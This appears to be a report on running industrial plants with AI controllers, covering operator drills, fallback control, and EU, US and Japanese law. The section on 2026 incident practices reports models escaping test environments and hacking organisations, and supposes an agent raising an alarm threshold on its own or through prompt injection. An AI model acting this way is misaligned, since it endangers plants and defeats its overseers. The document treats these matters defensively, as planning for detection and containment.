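A plant can run for long without its AI only if its people and conventional controls can still do the work. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too much on AI may lose the skills to run equipment safely by hand. Working a valve teaches an operator how far to move it and how long to wait before moving it again. Timing is probably harder to retain in a slow process, where an impatient operator may make a second correction before the first has taken effect. An operator who has not touched the valve for a year may have lost these skills while still knowing the written procedure perfectly.

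At Yokkaichi, an operator who joined after the AI took over could have four years' experience of the column but almost no practice at its hardest manual task. The conventional controls can deteriorate too. If a fallback loop has not run since the plant replaced a valve, it may still be tuned for the old one. Running the unit on fallback control for one day a month would test the equipment and give operators practice.

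Losing several AI controllers at once is much harder to manage than losing one. If each loop needs a minute of an operator's attention every 15 minutes, 20 loops need 20 minutes of work in that time, which is more than one person can do. A plant could lose all 20 controllers at once if they used the same vendor's model and the plant had to withdraw it. It would then need extra staff on call, or a plan for which units to shut down first.

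Drills can measure how quickly skills fade. A supervisor withdraws the AI without warning, on a simulator or on the real unit in calm conditions, and records:

- how long the operator takes to notice and to take control
- how far the level moves from its setpoint
- how many alarms sound, and whether the product stays within specification

If operators who practised last month keep the level within 3 points and those who last practised six months ago let it move by 8 points, yearly drills are too infrequent. Some drills should also take away the historian and the main screens, because an intrusion might do the same.

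A half-hour drill tests whether staff can take over from the AI, but not whether they can keep the plant running for days, as people tire and shifts change. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, argues that operational resilience should become a central aim of US policy on AI security. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, and some of its 18 recommendations concern resilience during disruption. A plant can test its resilience by running a unit without the AI for two full days, including the shift changes.

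### The October 2026 incident practices

The newest US guidance on AI incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), places no requirements on plants. Its ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Johnson (2026) explains in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that "super intelligence" is the US government's preferred term for AI. He reports that the guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

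The agencies add that the practices "may also apply to deployers", which would include a plant that runs an agent. NSA (2026) went further in its announcement and strongly encouraged all organisations that use AI to adopt them. A plant that did so might apply them like this:

| Stage | The agencies' practices | Possible use in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of staff | Limit the agent's access, write down when to stop it, and hold drills |
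| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; secure monitors | Raise an alarm after repeated refused commands, and keep the agent away from the alarm's settings |
| Respond | Evidence; shutting down undesired activity | Save the prompt and logs, and hand over to fallback control |
| Recover | Verified and stronger containment before the agent resumes | Close the route the agent used before restoring its authority |
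| Report | Affected parties, government and the public | Tell the vendor and any site that uses the same agent |

Some of the agencies' advice suits plants well. They want developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. They also say that an organisation should let AI attack its controls in a test only where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. A plant should therefore run such tests on a copy of its network. According to Johnson, the agencies caution against relying solely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain an agent, and want executives to hear the risks before deciding to pause or restart a project.

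Other parts need adapting. The agencies recommend mechanisms to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly, but terminating the tank's agent would leave its last setpoint in force. Their definition of an "SI control incident" is also too narrow to be a plant's only trigger for a response. It covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, and the agencies give unauthorised use of physical actuators as an example. An agent that raised an alarm threshold on its own would probably qualify. An agent that did so because of a prompt injection would not, because the agencies count an attacker's text as an instruction. An agent that chose a bad setpoint within its permitted range would not qualify either. The tank can overflow in all three cases, so the plant's response plan should start from the state of the process and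 leave classifying the incident until later.

Responsibility is also unsettled when a vendor runs the model for the plant's tank. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. It still lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work, along with updating NIST's general guide to incident response. Until that work is finished, the contract has to specify who preserves the model's logs, who can disable the model outside business hours and how soon the vendor must respond to a call.

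## Binding law and voluntary guidance

Whether the law requires a plant to take any of these precautions depends on where the plant is, what it makes and what its AI is meant to do. A water utility in France and a chemical plant in Texas could install the same model and have very different legal duties. The European Union (EU) has written the most detailed duties specifically for AI, and in July 2026 it moved some of them to a different law.

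### Law, standards, contracts and advice

| Kind of rule | Example | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The EU's Machinery Regulation | Authorities can penalise the company or take its product off the market |
| Harmonised standard | A European standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal | The company has to prove in some other way that it meets the law |
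| Contract term | 90 days' notice before a vendor replaces a model | The customer can claim damages or end the contract |
| Advice | The December 2025 guidance, the NIST profiles | No direct penalty |

A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity": authorities assume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A functional safety or industrial security standard provides this presumption only after the Commission has cited it under the law in question, even if engineers already respect it.

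A law can also require a contract to cover certain terms. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the provider of a high-risk AI system and the supplier of a model inside it must agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. Breaking this rule can now lead to a fine.

### The AI Act after July 2026

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its main duties for industrial AI on systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a pressure vessel, that EU law already regulates and that requires an independent assessment before sale. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, which includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

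The provider, usually the vendor, must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its training data, document the system and design it for logging and human oversight. The provider must also monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. The deployer, in this case the plant, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

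Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed these duties because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. It also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's list of product laws. The Act's duties apply directly to high-risk AI in Section A products, but for AI in Section B products they have to come from the product's own law.

The Commission must therefore add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by adopting a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. Those requirements must apply by August 2, 2028.

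| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| October 18, 2024 | Operators' cybersecurity duties under the NIS2 directive, through national laws |
| September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers' reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| January 20, 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| December 2, 2027 | AI Act duties for listed uses, including those in critical infrastructure |
| December 11, 2027 | The remaining main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act |
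| August 2, 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in Section A products; deadline for the new AI requirements for machinery |

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. It covers most powered equipment with moving parts, such as robots, pumps and compressors. It already contains rules relevant to AI, and these do not depend on the delegated act.

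| Subject | Requirement from January 2027 |
|---|---|
| All control systems | |
| Faults and attacks | Hardware faults, logic errors and reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts must not lead to hazardous situations |
| Learning | Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where this could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning |
| Lost connection | The machine must not start unexpectedly or fail to obey a stop command already given |
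| Software records | The machine must allow a log of interventions and safety software versions, kept for five years after each upload |
| Additional rules for self-evolving, autonomous machines | |
| Limits on action | The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space |
| Safety decisions | The machine must allow recording of data on how its safety software made decisions, kept for one year |
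| Correction | People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe |
| Communication | Where relevant, the machine must tell operators in an understandable way what it is going to do and why |

The rule on learning would let a robot learn a faster route between two points, but not a higher speed limit near people if that could hurt someone. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover how the machine's behaviour is intended to change after sale, as far as the manufacturer can foresee.

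Safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" always need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state. The same applies to such systems when they are built into a machine. The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A model that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether one whose weights are frozen after training, like the controller at Yokkaichi, does too.

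A factory can take on the manufacturer's legal duties by changing a machine it owns. This happens if the original manufacturer did not plan the change, the change adds a hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs certain new protective measures. The change may be purely digital. For example, a factory that connects an AI to an old press and then has to add a guard and alter the safety controls could become legally responsible for the modified press.

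### Cybersecurity duties

The Cyber Resilience Act (2024) applies to manufacturers of connected hardware and software, with or without AI. They must now report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. From December 2027, new products must also be secure by default. Manufacturers must keep a list of software components and handle vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. A plant that expects to use a controller for 15 years should check how many of those years the support period covers.

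The Act also requires manufacturers to provide security fixes separately from new functions where technically feasible. This could let a plant fix a weakness in its AI server without accepting a new model. The Act generally does not cover an AI that runs only in the vendor's cloud, unless a product needs that AI to perform one of the product's functions.

The Act does not require a vendor to report that its model chose a bad setpoint when there was no security problem. A high-risk system that meets the Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

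NIS2, an EU directive from 2022, applies mainly to medium-sized and large operators in sectors that include energy, drinking water, waste water, chemicals and some manufacturing. They must manage risks from suppliers, control access, prepare for incidents and plan how to keep operating. Senior managers must approve these measures and can be held liable for failures. After a significant incident, the operator must send an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Several member states passed their national laws late, so a company with plants in different countries needs to check the law in each.

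### Classifying three systems

A trained model monitors a robot cell through a camera and stops the robot when someone comes near. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include a nearly identical system as an example of AI with a safety function. The system is high-risk, but because the robot is machinery, the resulting legal duties apply through the Machinery Regulation.

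If the camera's model counts as self-evolving, a notified body must assess it. If not, the camera is still a protective device that detects people, and its manufacturer can avoid a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, reports that no harmonised standards for AI in machinery are available yet. The manufacturer should plan for a notified body's assessment either way.

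An AI model can protect a water supply by monitoring pressure in the mains and closing a valve before a pipe bursts. The AI Act lists this use, so the Act's duties apply directly from December 2, 2027. The provider can normally carry out the assessment itself, without a notified body. Requiring an operator to approve each command does not change the classification because, as the European Commission explains, human involvement cannot change the system's purpose.

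However, the draft counts the system as high-risk only if a member state has identified the utility as critical under the EU's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this route "a narrow gateway". A vendor may not know whether a customer has been identified as critical. The Commission answers that a utility can require compliance in its contract without revealing its status, and that a smaller utility can ask for the same terms.

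Suppose a European chemical plant installs an AI controller like the one at Yokkaichi to save steam in a distillation column. Making chemicals is not a listed use, and saving steam is not a safety function. AI-specific duties would probably not apply to the controller, provided that its failure could not endanger anyone.

Whether the AI meets that condition depends on the equipment around it. In the Commission's example of a household gas appliance, an AI that only improves combustion efficiency is still a safety component if its failure could cause a carbon monoxide hazard, fire or explosion. If a bad valve command could overpressure the column, and the AI is part of pressure equipment that needs an independent assessment, the AI could be high-risk. The AI Act would then impose the duties directly, starting in August 2028, because pressure equipment stayed in Section A. A plant that relies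 on a separate trip and relief valve to rule out this hazard should keep a record of the analysis.

### Physical authority without AI-specific duties

These categories only loosely match how much physical control an AI has. The Commission's draft counts a translation tool for public transport control centres as high-risk because misunderstandings between staff and drivers could endanger people. It excludes AI that optimises infrastructure and the whole oil sector. An AI that sets feed rates at a refinery would therefore be high-risk only if it qualified as a safety component of a regulated product.

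The same mismatch occurs with robots. AI that stops a robot's arm when someone approaches is high-risk, but AI that steers the arm may not be, even if a mistake could injure someone. This is because ordinary industrial robots do not need an independent assessment. The Machinery Regulation's general requirements still apply to the steering.

A backup can also take an AI out of the high-risk class. For critical infrastructure, the Commission recommends considering whether a separate system could prevent the harm. If the water tank has an independent high-level switch, an AI that also guards against overflow might not count as a safety component. This makes some sense, since the switch reduces the risk. But the switch can fail, and the utility could avoid the Act's logging and oversight duties for an AI that moves valves.

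The draft may be too narrow for infrastructure, where it counts AI as a safety component only if it is meant to protect something. The July amendment, which came two months later, includes any AI whose failure "would endanger health and safety", whatever its purpose. So an AI that saves pumping energy could qualify if a mistake might burst a main and hurt someone. The European Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026.

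Older systems have a further exemption. If a vendor lawfully sells one unit of a water-protection system before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed. The exemption spares utilities from replacing working equipment but also gives vendors a reason not to improve old designs.

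LLM agents raise a different problem, because the classification depends on the purpose that the provider states. The developer of a general-purpose agent may never have intended it for a waterworks. If a critical utility uses the agent to protect its mains, the utility becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A utility should therefore read the original provider's terms of use before starting such a project.

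Even without AI-specific duties, other laws apply to the column's controller. NIS2 may require the plant's operator to secure it. If the site holds large quantities of dangerous substances, the EU's Seveso III directive requires a safety management system that covers changes to the plant. Neither law requires anyone to show that the controller's training data were sound.

### The dispute over machinery

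Industry wanted machinery moved to Section B to avoid duplicate work. *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, welcomed the end of "double conformity assessment" and put the saving at up to €600,000 for a typical small or medium-sized company in the first year. EUROGIP also expects that manufacturers will no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine.

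The saving is probably smaller than "double assessment" implies, because the AI Act already made its requirements part of the existing assessment for Section A products. The Commission's draft describes this as a single compliance framework. But manufacturers would still have had to follow two sets of legal requirements, and one set is easier, especially for a small company.

Trade unions fear that the move leaves a gap in worker protection. A gap could open if the Commission misses its deadline, because the AI Act's duties would not automatically apply in the meantime and manufacturers would have only the Machinery Regulation's existing rules to follow. The timing alone does not create a gap, since the AI Act's duties for machinery would not have applied before August 2028 either.

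The gap in employers' duties is more definite. The delegated act must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. It does not have to reflect Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties and requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI in the workplace. The duty to tell workers will apply to a model that shuts down a pressure vessel but not to a camera that stops a robot beside the same workers.

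A 1989 EU directive on workplace safety fills part of the gap by requiring employers to consult workers about the safety effects of new technology. It does not specifically require employers to keep an AI's logs or assign someone to oversee it. The delegated act could require manufacturers to explain how to do both, but the Machinery Regulation mainly governs how companies design and sell machines, so it is poorly suited to controlling how employers use them.

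### The United States and Japan

The US has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's high-risk duties for industrial control. Most guidance on AI in OT is voluntary, but some sector rules are binding and apply whether or not AI is involved:

- The reliability standards for the bulk power system include mandatory rules on electronic access and configuration changes. They mostly leave out local distribution.
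- The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires plants with more than set quantities of hazardous chemicals to assess the safety effects of a change to the process before making it. Giving an AI control of a column's valves would normally be such a change.
- The Transportation Security Administration has used security directives since 2021 to require critical pipeline operators to separate their office and control networks.
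- Community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess risks to their automated systems and update the assessment every five years. The law requires an assessment but does not set minimum controls for AI.

OSHA has no specific standard for robots, so a camera that protects workers would fall mainly under its general rule on machine guarding and the employer's general duty to provide a safe workplace.

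Japan also relies mostly on existing safety law. Under its 2025 law on promoting AI, businesses are expected to cooperate with government policy but face no fines, and the three ministries' method for assessing AI in plants is voluntary. The High Pressure Gas Safety Act is binding and covers many petrochemical plants. Since December 2023, it has given operators with advanced safety management, which can include AI use, more freedom over inspections and permits. This gives companies an incentive to use AI for safety, whereas the EU mainly adds duties.

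| System | EU | US | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera that stops a robot | Machinery Regulation, with added AI requirements by August 2028 | General machine-guarding rule | Workplace safety rules for industrial robots |
| AI that protects a water supply | AI Act from December 2027, if the utility is critical | Risk assessment for all but the smallest systems | Waterworks law; government screening of key equipment at designated utilities |
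| AI that saves steam in a column | Probably no AI-specific duties; NIS2 and Seveso III may apply | OSHA's rules on hazardous chemicals, above set quantities | High Pressure Gas Safety Act, if the column handles such gas |

For the column, the US rule on changes may matter more in practice than the AI Act. The US rule applies because the process is hazardous, so the plant cannot avoid it by describing the AI as a way to save steam. But it lets the plant decide what evidence about a trained model is good enough.
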